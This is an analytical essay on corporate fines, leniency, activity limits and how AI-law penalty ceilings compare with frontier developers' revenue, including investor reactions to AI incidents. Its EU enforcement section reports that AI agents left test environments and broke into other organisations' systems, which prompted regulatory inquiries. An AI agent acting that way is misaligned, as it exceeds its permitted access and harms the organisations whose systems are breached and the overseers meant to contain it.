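Suppose employees commit ten offences a year, the authorities discover 10% of them, and the company pays $100 million for each one discovered. Its expected penalty is $100 million a year. If it spends $10 million on internal investigations, employees commit only six offences, but the authorities discover half of them. The expected penalty rises to $300 million, so the company is better off not investigating, and doubling the fine would widen the gap.

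Arlen and Kraakman would solve this by fining a company much less if it has monitored its staff, reported what it found and helped the authorities. If the fine for a reported offence falls to $20 million, the company expects to pay $60 million plus $10 million for investigations, less than the original $100 million. The authorities also get the evidence they need to punish the individuals responsible. Alexander and Arlen add that a large reputational loss can discourage companies from investigating for the same reason, and that leniency can offset it.

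An AI developer that tests a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities creates documents that a plaintiff could use in court. If the law punishes all harmful releases equally, a cautious lawyer might advise fewer tests. A law that reduced penalties for developers that tested and reported honestly would remove this problem, but only if regulators could tell a serious test from a superficial one.

Leniency also has a drawback, because prosecutors may give a company credit for cooperation and never charge anyone. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, examined 306 agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which American prosecutors deferred or declined the prosecution of a company. The prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of the cases.

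#### What happens to managers named in fraud cases

Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that managers often do face punishment for accounting fraud. In a second paper from 2008, they traced 2,206 people whom American authorities had named as responsible for false accounting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and their companies had explicitly fired most of them. The authorities brought criminal charges against 28%, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

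This is strong evidence that companies don't routinely protect guilty managers. But the study covers only people the authorities named, and in many corporate cases the authorities name nobody. Accounting fraud also harms the company's own investors, who then have a reason to remove the managers and some power to do it. Investors may be more forgiving of a manager whose decision made them money and hurt strangers. The 93% figure is therefore probably too high for executives who approve a risky AI release.

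#### Clawbacks and personal liability

The bank Wells Fargo made unusually large clawbacks of executive pay after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. The board took back or cancelled about $69 million in pay awarded to the chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $67 million awarded to Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. Other executives could see that they might lose pay even after they had earned it.

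Since 2023, American rules have required listed companies to recover executives' excess bonuses when they correct their accounts, whether or not the executives did anything wrong. The rules do not cover unsafe products, so a developer whose model causes a disaster would not have to recover any bonuses unless its accounts were also wrong. Its board could adopt a broader rule, but paying bonuses three or five years after a release would be more effective, because withholding money is easier than getting it back.

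Managers who are personally liable can lose more than their bonus. The three Purdue executives pleaded guilty under a doctrine that makes senior managers of drug and food companies responsible for violations they could have prevented, even if they did not know about them. A similar rule for AI would give the person who approves a release a strong reason to ask about the tests.

Insurance can cancel much of this effect, as it did for Meta's directors, although it generally does not cover criminal fines and cannot cover prison. Proving individual guilt is also difficult when dozens of people contributed to a decision. And a harsh rule may discourage careful people from accepting responsibility for safety, or lead managers to avoid written warnings. Requiring a named executive at a frontier developer to certify that safety reports are accurate seems more workable than imposing liability for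 every harm a model causes, because a court can decide whether someone lied more easily than whether a release was reasonable.

### Limits on activity

Regulators can also restrict what a company does until it fixes a problem. In three American cases, these restrictions mattered much more than the related fines.

| Company | Fines | Limit on activity |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | $185 million in 2016 for unauthorised accounts | Total assets no higher than about $1.95 trillion, February 2018 to June 2025 |
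| Boeing | $3.1 million, proposed in 2025 for safety violations in 2023 and 2024 | 38 737 MAX aircraft a month from January 2024, raised to 42 in October 2025 |
| Cruise | About $2.1 million in 2024 after an accident and incomplete reports | No driverless cars in California from October 2023 |

The longer a limit on a company's activity lasts, the more money the company loses, and it can end the limit sooner by improving. This gives even a company that has already been caught a reason to change, whereas a fine is the same whether the company repairs its faults in one year or ten.

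#### Wells Fargo

The US Federal Reserve imposed the asset cap on a Friday evening. The following Monday, Wells Fargo's shares fell 9.2% while the market fell 4.1%. The difference of about five percentage points was worth roughly $16 billion, more than eighty times the 2016 fine.

Under the Federal Reserve's cap on its assets, Wells Fargo had barely grown by the end of 2024, while JPMorgan's assets had risen from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. Some of that gap would have opened anyway, since a bank with a damaged reputation tends to grow slowly. But Wells Fargo gave every full-time employee $2,000 when the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, so it evidently considered the cap a heavy burden.

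To satisfy the regulator, the bank replaced directors, rebuilt its risk controls and submitted to outside reviews. This took more than seven years, and early progress was poor. Pressure from the cap eventually led to the controls the regulator wanted, but it did not quickly end the bank's misconduct. In 2022 the bank agreed to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, and some of that mishandling had continued under the cap.

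The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets also burdened the bank's customers. In April 2020 the Fed had to relax the cap so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

#### Boeing's production cap

The FAA capped 737 MAX production less than three weeks after the door-plug accident. It wanted Boeing to improve its quality control before increasing production, and in October 2025 it judged that the company had improved enough to build 42 of the aircraft a month.

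The cost of the cap itself is hard to estimate. Boeing lost $11.8 billion in 2024 and delivered 348 aircraft, down from 528 the year before, but it had also slowed its own production to fix defects, and a strike closed its factories for almost two months. For much of the period it built fewer than the 38 aircraft a month the cap allowed, so the cap wasn't limiting production. The cap mattered more because it limited later growth. Managers could no longer speed up the line to make up for lost deliveries, which removed one of the pressures that lead workers to skip steps. Airlines had to wait longer for their aircraft.

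#### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

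The suspension immediately removed the danger in California, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country. Its chief executive resigned within a month. In December it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. The later fines, including $500,000 for a false report to federal investigators, were trivial by comparison.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably hastened the exit by setting Cruise back a year and badly damaging its reputation, but Cruise was already losing huge sums. Other robotaxi companies were left with one less competitor, and they could learn from the case that withholding information from a regulator may harm a company more than the accident itself.

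A comparable limit on a frontier developer might freeze new subscriptions or suspend a model, a power that the European Union has already given its regulators. Such an order would hurt businesses that had built products on the model, just as the bank's cap hurt borrowers, so regulators may hesitate to use it. A freeze on the next release would spare existing customers. Unlike a fine, it would also take away the lead that makes an early release so valuable in a race.

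### How often penalised companies offend again

The cases of Meta, Boeing and Purdue cannot show how often penalties fail, because companies that paid once and then obeyed the law rarely become examples. To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to track every company penalised in a given year.

The best-known American figure comes from Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, who said in October 2021 that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant criminal settlements with companies involved a company that had settled with the department before. This is the share of cases that involve repeat offenders, which can differ greatly from the share of penalised companies that offend again. Suppose 1,000 companies settle in one decade and 100 of them settle again in the next, alongside 400 new offenders. Repeat offenders make up 20% of the second decade's cases, although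 only 10% of the original companies settled again.

Either number could overstate or understate reoffending. It leaves out companies that offended again but escaped punishment or were punished by another agency. It also includes some companies whose second case concerned conduct from before the first settlement, or an unrelated offence in a distant subsidiary. The figure of over 40% for repeat bribery actions has similar problems.

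*Corporate Crime* (1980), by Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager, counted federal actions against large American manufacturers in 1975 and 1976. About 8% of the companies studied, 38 in all, were responsible for 52% of the violations. Some of these companies may have had more violations because they were large, with more factories to inspect and more employees who could break a rule. A fair comparison would count violations per factory or per employee, and for AI developers perhaps per model released.

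## What AI laws can fine a developer, compared with its revenue

Meta could easily pay its $5 billion privacy fine because it had grown so much since the alleged misconduct began. Frontier developers are growing faster than Meta did, and most of the laws written for them cap penalties far below $5 billion. Some of these laws also contain few rules about releases. California can penalize a developer for failing to publish a safety report, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any rule there.

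### What triggers a fine

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for finished products such as chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on models. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules on models
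- ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer
- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The rules on models cover dangerous releases at least indirectly, because developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale threats to public health or security. A developer that releases a model without adequate safeguards may therefore be in breach even if its paperwork is complete.

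Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which covers finished products, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of many other duties (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*). Since 2 December 2026, the banned practices have included supplying AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer could therefore face a higher maximum fine for a chatbot that makes such images than for a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

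Three American states have laws on frontier models, and they are close copies of one another. The first, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026 (text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, lists nearly the same violations. The Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, adds a violation for skipping an independent audit. The penalties below apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only a state's attorney general can sue to collect them.

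| Law | Conduct that triggers a penalty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 101 | Breaking the rules on models, including the duty to reduce systemic risks; obstructing the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU, Article 99 | Banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| California | Missing documents, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
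| New York | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | As in California, plus skipping an audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

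None of the three states penalises a developer simply for releasing a dangerous model. If a model helped someone build a weapon that killed 100 people, the developer would normally have 15 days to report the incident in California and 72 hours in New York. It would owe a penalty for failing to report, but not for the deaths. The victims' families could still sue for damages under ordinary law, which these penalty ceilings do not limit.

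The rule requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks comes closest to covering a release. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and a vague one is harder to violate. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. A developer can also loosen its framework before a release if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

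Lawmakers had considered tougher versions. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but an amendment later removed this ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing cost $1 billion, the penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

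### The ceilings in minutes and days of revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to press reports. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. At the $50 billion a year reported for the end of November, it takes in $1 million every 10 to 11 minutes, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about half an hour's revenue.

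The EU's maximum fine rises with a developer's turnover, but it is based on an earlier year's figure. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of that year's revenue. If the developer's revenue has since grown sevenfold, the same fine is about a day and a half of current revenue.

| Company | 2025 turnover | 3% of it | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Below $9 billion (press) | Below $270 million | 1.5 days at $65 billion a year (press) |
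| OpenAI | About $13 billion (press) | About $390 million | Just under 3 days at $50 billion a year (press) |
| Meta | $201 billion (accounts) | $6.0 billion | 11 days at the 2025 rate |
| Alphabet | $402.8 billion (accounts) | $12.1 billion | 11 days at the 2025 rate |

Anthropic's annualized revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Because the rate had been rising all year, the company's 2025 revenue must have been less than $9 billion, and a fine of 3% of that revenue would be less than $270 million. According to a source cited by Reuters, the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, which is about $178 million a day.

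The maximum fine is probably far below even $270 million. If Anthropic's run rate grew at a constant percentage rate from about $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, its revenue for the year was only about $3.6 billion. The maximum fine would then be about $110 million, or 15 hours of revenue at the July 2026 rate.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the Act's 3% cap on fines applies to the turnover of the whole group. Alphabet's maximum fine therefore depends mostly on advertising revenue, and SpaceXAI's would include revenue from rockets and satellites. Alphabet's maximum is about 9% of its 2025 profit and about 30 times OpenAI's maximum, although a three-month lead in AI may be worth more to OpenAI than to Alphabet.

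These figures all assume the relevant year is 2025. Article 101 refers only to the "preceding financial year". EU courts have generally read similar wording in competition law as the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the offence. If they read the AI Act the same way, a slow investigation raises the ceiling for a growing company. Suppose Anthropic has revenue of $65 billion in 2027 and the Commission fines it in 2028 over a model released in 2026. The ceiling would be $1.95 billion, about seven times the $270 million. The day-and-a-half figure holds for a fine imposed in 2026 but is too low for one imposed after a long case.

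The Commission also tends to set fines far below the maximum. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Each fine was around 1.5% of the maximum. At that rate, a developer facing a maximum of $270 million would be fined about $4 million. But Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the EU's Court of Justice can raise or reduce a fine.

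### Compared with the fine that would deter

In the earlier example, an early release was worth $2 billion to the developer, which had a 20% chance of paying a fine three years later. Only a fine above $13.3 billion would deter it. The last column of the table below gives the largest gain that each maximum fine could outweigh under the same assumptions.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of $13.3 billion | Largest gain it could outweigh |
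|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.008% | $150,000 |
| AI Act, Anthropic, 2025 turnover | $270 million | 2% | $41 million |
| AI Act, OpenAI, 2025 turnover | $390 million | 3% | $59 million |
| AI Act, Anthropic, turnover of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 15% | $293 million |
| AI Act, Alphabet, 2025 turnover | $12.1 billion | 91% | $1.8 billion |

Only Alphabet's maximum fine comes close. But much of the shortfall comes from the low chance of having to pay. If a $1.95 billion fine were certain and immediate, it would almost cancel the $2 billion gain.

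#### Counting violations

The state laws limit the penalty for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. A developer would need 13,300 violations at $1 million each to reach the required fine. The same false statement made in all three states could bring only $3 million in first-violation penalties.

If a court treated each day that a developer broke its framework as a separate violation, a year of violations could bring fines of up to $365 million in California and almost $1.1 billion in New York. The Illinois law gives some reason to doubt that courts will count this way. It sets an explicit penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year plus any unpaid fees, for operating without a current disclosure statement. The law has no such daily penalty for breaking a framework, which suggests that legislators did not intend one.

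A court could also count each user who read a misleading statement as a separate violation. The resulting fines would be enormous, but judges rarely impose them, and did not in the Dish Network case.

Two federal bills would impose daily penalties. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one on 24 September 2026, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A developer that released a model three months early and committed one violation throughout would owe up to about $23 million. Even if payment were certain and immediate, the developer would have to commit 88 violations simultaneously for the penalties to cancel a $2 billion gain. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before deploying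 them, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Three months of violation would cost at least $91 million, and the bill sets no maximum. It is the only one of these American measures that would penalise a release directly.

### Enforcement up to early December 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

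Within a month, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. One set asked leading developers, whom the Commission did not name, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

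A request for information is an early step, but a company can be fined just for ignoring it or giving a misleading answer. Businesses that build products on a model can also file complaints against its developer. They know the model well and may notice problems that the AI Office would miss.

In October the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information and said officials were assessing the replies. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups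 were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The case against the two companies may be difficult because the AI Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during that research. If the Commission succeeds, developers would have a reason to be careful before releasing a model. The state laws try to encourage this care mainly by requiring summaries of internal risks.

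By early December the Commission had not announced a fine on any frontier developer under the Act. A decision could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 under another law, the Digital Services Act, and fined it €120 million two years later. The Commission is also investigating Grok under that law, which caps fines at 6% of turnover.

A US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually cannot seek a fine for a first act of deception, only for breaking an order like the one Facebook accepted in 2012. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, so the size of any later fine would again depend on how many violations a court counted. For now, developers mainly risk legal costs, disclosure and an order that would restrict them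 later.

### What AI companies have paid, and whether they changed

AI companies have made their largest payments under older copyright and privacy laws, and those cases are also the best evidence so far of how the companies respond to having to pay.

#### Anthropic and the pirated books

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement covered about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each. A judge had ruled in June that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

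The sum is more than five times the maximum fine Anthropic could have faced under the AI Act, based on its 2025 turnover. It is so large because copyright damages are counted per book. American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 per work, so a trial could have cost Anthropic between about $360 million and $72 billion. Authors could also sue on their own behalf, whereas the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for victims to sue.

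The $1.5 billion settlement equalled about 30% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time, around $5 billion. The company could pay because it had announced $13 billion of new investment three days earlier. By the following July, the settlement equalled just over eight days of revenue.

Anthropic had changed how it obtained books before authors sued it in August 2024. According to the judge's ruling, the company had, for legal reasons, become less keen on training with pirated books, and in 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk and scanning them. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have deterred the company, much as American power plants cut emissions to avoid being sued. But Anthropic kept the pirated files, and the settlement required it to destroy them but not to withdraw any model. The case shows that a developer will pay for a lawful substitute when one exists, which is easier than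 giving up a release.

#### OpenAI in Italy

At the end of March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a check on users' ages.

The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about 20 months after those changes. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026. The fine equaled about three hours of OpenAI's revenue at its November run rate.

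OpenAI changed its product in response to the order, before there was a fine, which makes the effects of the two penalties unusually easy to separate. But the changes were cheap, and OpenAI lost one national market for a month. It would have resisted more strongly if the order had required it to retrain a model or remove a profitable capability.

#### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool to search them. It is the clearest example of an AI company that ignored its fines, though it is not a frontier developer. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that European privacy law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the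 EU. It had not paid by late 2025, when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria.

Clearview's conduct did not improve. Its database grew from about 10 billion images in 2021 to more than 60 billion in 2025, by the company's count.

American courts had more success, because Clearview does business in the United States. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment in another case, so in 2025 a judge approved a settlement similar to Coffee's equity fine, which gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have European customers and offices, so they could not ignore a fine as Clearview did unless they were willing to leave Europe.

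### The fine or the power to restrict a model

Critics who think the EU's maximum fine is too small to matter have a convincing case for Anthropic and OpenAI, based on their 2025 turnover, but a much weaker one for Alphabet and Meta. A company that expects to gain $2 billion from releasing a model early will not delay the release to avoid a possible fine of a few hundred million dollars three years later, and would instead treat the fine as what Cooter calls a price.

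Defenders of the Act can argue that the fine is a smaller threat than the Commission's power to seek to have a model restricted or removed from the European market. According to Mondaq, if a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, then require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability.

Suppose EU customers provide a fifth of a developer's revenue. OpenAI would then lose about $27 million in revenue for each day its models were unavailable there, and its losses would pass the $390 million ceiling on fines on the fifteenth day. Anthropic's would pass its $270 million ceiling after eight days. Profit would fall by less than revenue, since the company would also save computing costs. But customers who moved to a rival might not return, and a developer could not know how long the restriction would last. Limits on business activity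 had a similar advantage over fines at Wells Fargo and Boeing.

A fine is a greater threat to a conglomerate like Alphabet than a restriction on its AI models would be. Restricting Gemini would leave most of Alphabet's advertising revenue untouched, while the fine would be a percentage of the whole group's revenue. For companies that sell little except AI, the restriction is the greater threat.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the stated punishment for refusing, in Article 101, is a fine with the same 3% ceiling. A developer that thinks the fine is too small to matter could in theory refuse the request too. Refusing openly would still be risky, because the Commission could fine the company again and European businesses would hesitate to build products on a model that regulators had told its developer to withdraw.

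Political pressure may be the larger obstacle. A restriction would disrupt European companies that depend on the model. Bloomberg reports that formal investigations alone could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Developers will take the threat of a restriction less seriously if they expect the Commission to back down. Italy's order against ChatGPT is evidence that a regulator can act within days and get a response within weeks, but few Italian businesses relied on the product in 2023.

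## How investors and customers responded to AI incidents

Under most AI laws, OpenAI and Anthropic face fines worth a few days' revenue or less, so much of the deterrence would have to come from investors and customers. Researchers have begun to measure how investors respond when AI causes harm. They have mostly studied companies that use AI or that sell many things besides AI, because the main American frontier developers other than Google and Meta were private until 2026.

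### Share prices after AI incidents

The most alarming estimate comes from a study of only five American banks and financial companies. In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found that these companies had an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

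Durongkadej and colleagues report that five companies lost an average of 21% of their value after AI incidents, far more than companies lost after other kinds of failure. British financial companies that had mistreated their customers or investors lost an average of 2.62%, and North American companies lost about 0.8% after cyber incidents. With only five companies, one very large loss could account for most of the average. If one company lost 85% of its value and the other four lost about 5% each, the average would still be 21%, but it would not be statistically significant (t = −1.3). Durongkadej and colleagues also report that the companies with incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others. The incidents may have caused those problems, or the companies may already have been losing value for other reasons.

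In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) used a larger sample of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and they fell more at small companies and after more recent failures. Inaccurate results had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

This ranking roughly fits the idea that the market penalty depends on who is harmed. Every customer can worry about an inaccurate product, while an unfair system often harms job applicants or others who buy nothing from the company. Privacy failures don't fit the idea as well, because they usually hurt a company's own users but had less effect than safety failures, which can hurt both users and bystanders.

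An AI error can also be expensive without harming anyone. In February 2023 an advertisement showed Bard, Google's new chatbot, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind.

Share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk, according to *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang, 2026), as summarized in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The warning may have led investors to expect some incidents. Or the companies that disclose AI risks may mostly be very large, so a single failure barely moves their shares. Eight companies account for 87% of the disclosed incidents in the data from *Whose Risks Count?*,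 which makes the second explanation plausible.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose in their securities filings any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. They therefore have to disclose harm to strangers only if it threatens the company's finances, so the filings are a rough guide to which harms companies expect to pay for.

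Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed an annual report beforehand and another regular report afterwards, so they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

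In 950 of these cases, or 50%, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. It disclosed the risk both before and after in 845 cases, only after in 99, and only before in seven.

| Type of incident | Share with no disclosure before or after |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as false answers and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55% to 64%, depending on the type |
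| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 98% |

The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society. This gap also appears within individual companies, so differences between companies do not explain it. Alphabet had warned in advance of the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and Microsoft for 60%, but neither had done so for any of its harms to society. Chance doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, the existing warnings covered 29% of harms to society in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data.

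Companies told investors about only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a company had already warned of the relevant type of risk, it usually left the warning unchanged or revised it in ways unrelated to the incident. Many warnings also covered only the company's own losses. Companies had warned of the relevant risk in 383 incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, and for 245 of these the warnings named only the company as harmed.

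Allmendinger and colleagues infer that a harm appears in the filings when someone can make the company pay for it. A person whose private data leaks can complain, sue or leave. When AI makes the news less reliable for everyone, any one reader would struggle to claim damages. Victims of scam advertisements are easier to identify, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. This may be why 42% of fraud incidents are missing from the filings.

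The inference is reasonable, but the study measured warnings, not costs. A missing warning could mean that the harm cost the company nothing, that the company failed to mention the cost, or that the cost was too small to matter to investors. The third explanation may fit Amazon and Apple. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72. Their systems had injured workers or failed customers, which costs money, but perhaps not enough to concern investors in companies that large.

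Companies can also start warning about harms that cost them no more than before. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society, the share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% afterwards. These harms are very unlikely to have become so much more expensive so quickly, so lawyers probably added AI to their standard lists of risks after ChatGPT appeared. Yet 96% of harms to society still went undisclosed after the start of 2024, which suggests that even lawyers writing very broad warnings didn't expect those harms to affect their companies' finances.

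The study provides little evidence about frontier developers, because private companies do not make these filings. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but the comparison excluded all of OpenAI's incidents. Anthropic's listing makes it subject to the disclosure rules, so researchers will be able to compare its future incidents with the warnings in its filings.

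### Whether investors charge for AI risk in advance

Investors could also penalise careless AI developers even when no incident has occurred. A risk is "priced" if investors demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to it. That lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether U.S. share prices reflect AI risks, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles published from 2016 to 2025. She grouped the articles by type of AI risk, measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the news about each type, and compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares. She found a reliable difference only for news classified under misinformation, where the most sensitive shares returned 0.49% to 0.57% more per month after adjustment for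 the usual market factors. She found no reliable difference for news about privacy and security, malicious use, or social and environmental harm.

The "misinformation" label is misleading, because peaks in that news came mostly from AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen suggests that the sensitive shares do well when policy becomes clearer, and that investors want a higher return for the risk that it becomes less clear. If so, that return compensates them for uncertainty about regulation and may not reflect harm at all. Her data did not contain a usable series of news about AI system failures, so the study could not test whether investors price the danger of a badly tested model.

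Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, argue that investors penalize companies for some AI harms. They used ESG scores, which rate how companies manage environmental, social and governance risks, and tracked American share prices for about two weeks around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies with the lowest scores had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about 1% for those with the highest. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most. Low-scoring companies also underperformed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman.

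Share option prices suggest that investors had become more worried about large losses at the low-scoring companies, while analysts' profit forecasts did not change. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk of an AI scandal. As further evidence, they report that a portfolio that bought low-scoring, AI-exposed companies and bet against high-scoring ones earned about 55% over 2023 and 2024.

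That return is far too large to support their explanation. In a common valuation formula, a company's value equals next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of profits. If the gap is five percentage points, a rise of only 0.2 points a year in the required return would cut the value by 4%. Investors would then earn less than half a percent extra over two years as compensation for the risk. Most of the 55% must come from something else, perhaps general enthusiasm for AI, and that also weakens the case that scandal risk explains the original fall.

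Both risk-pricing studies also bear only indirectly on risky releases. Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies, so their results concern businesses that adopt AI rather than develop it.

### Returns when developers release models

If investors reliably rewarded AI model releases and only sometimes punished harm, the stock market would encourage developers to take risks. But most of the evidence on releases concerns the shares of companies other than the one releasing the model.

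In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models, to identify companies whose share prices tended to rise when worldwide AI use grew faster. Around releases by frontier developers, these companies' shares outperformed those of the companies least exposed to AI growth by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for standard market factors, the difference was 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect.

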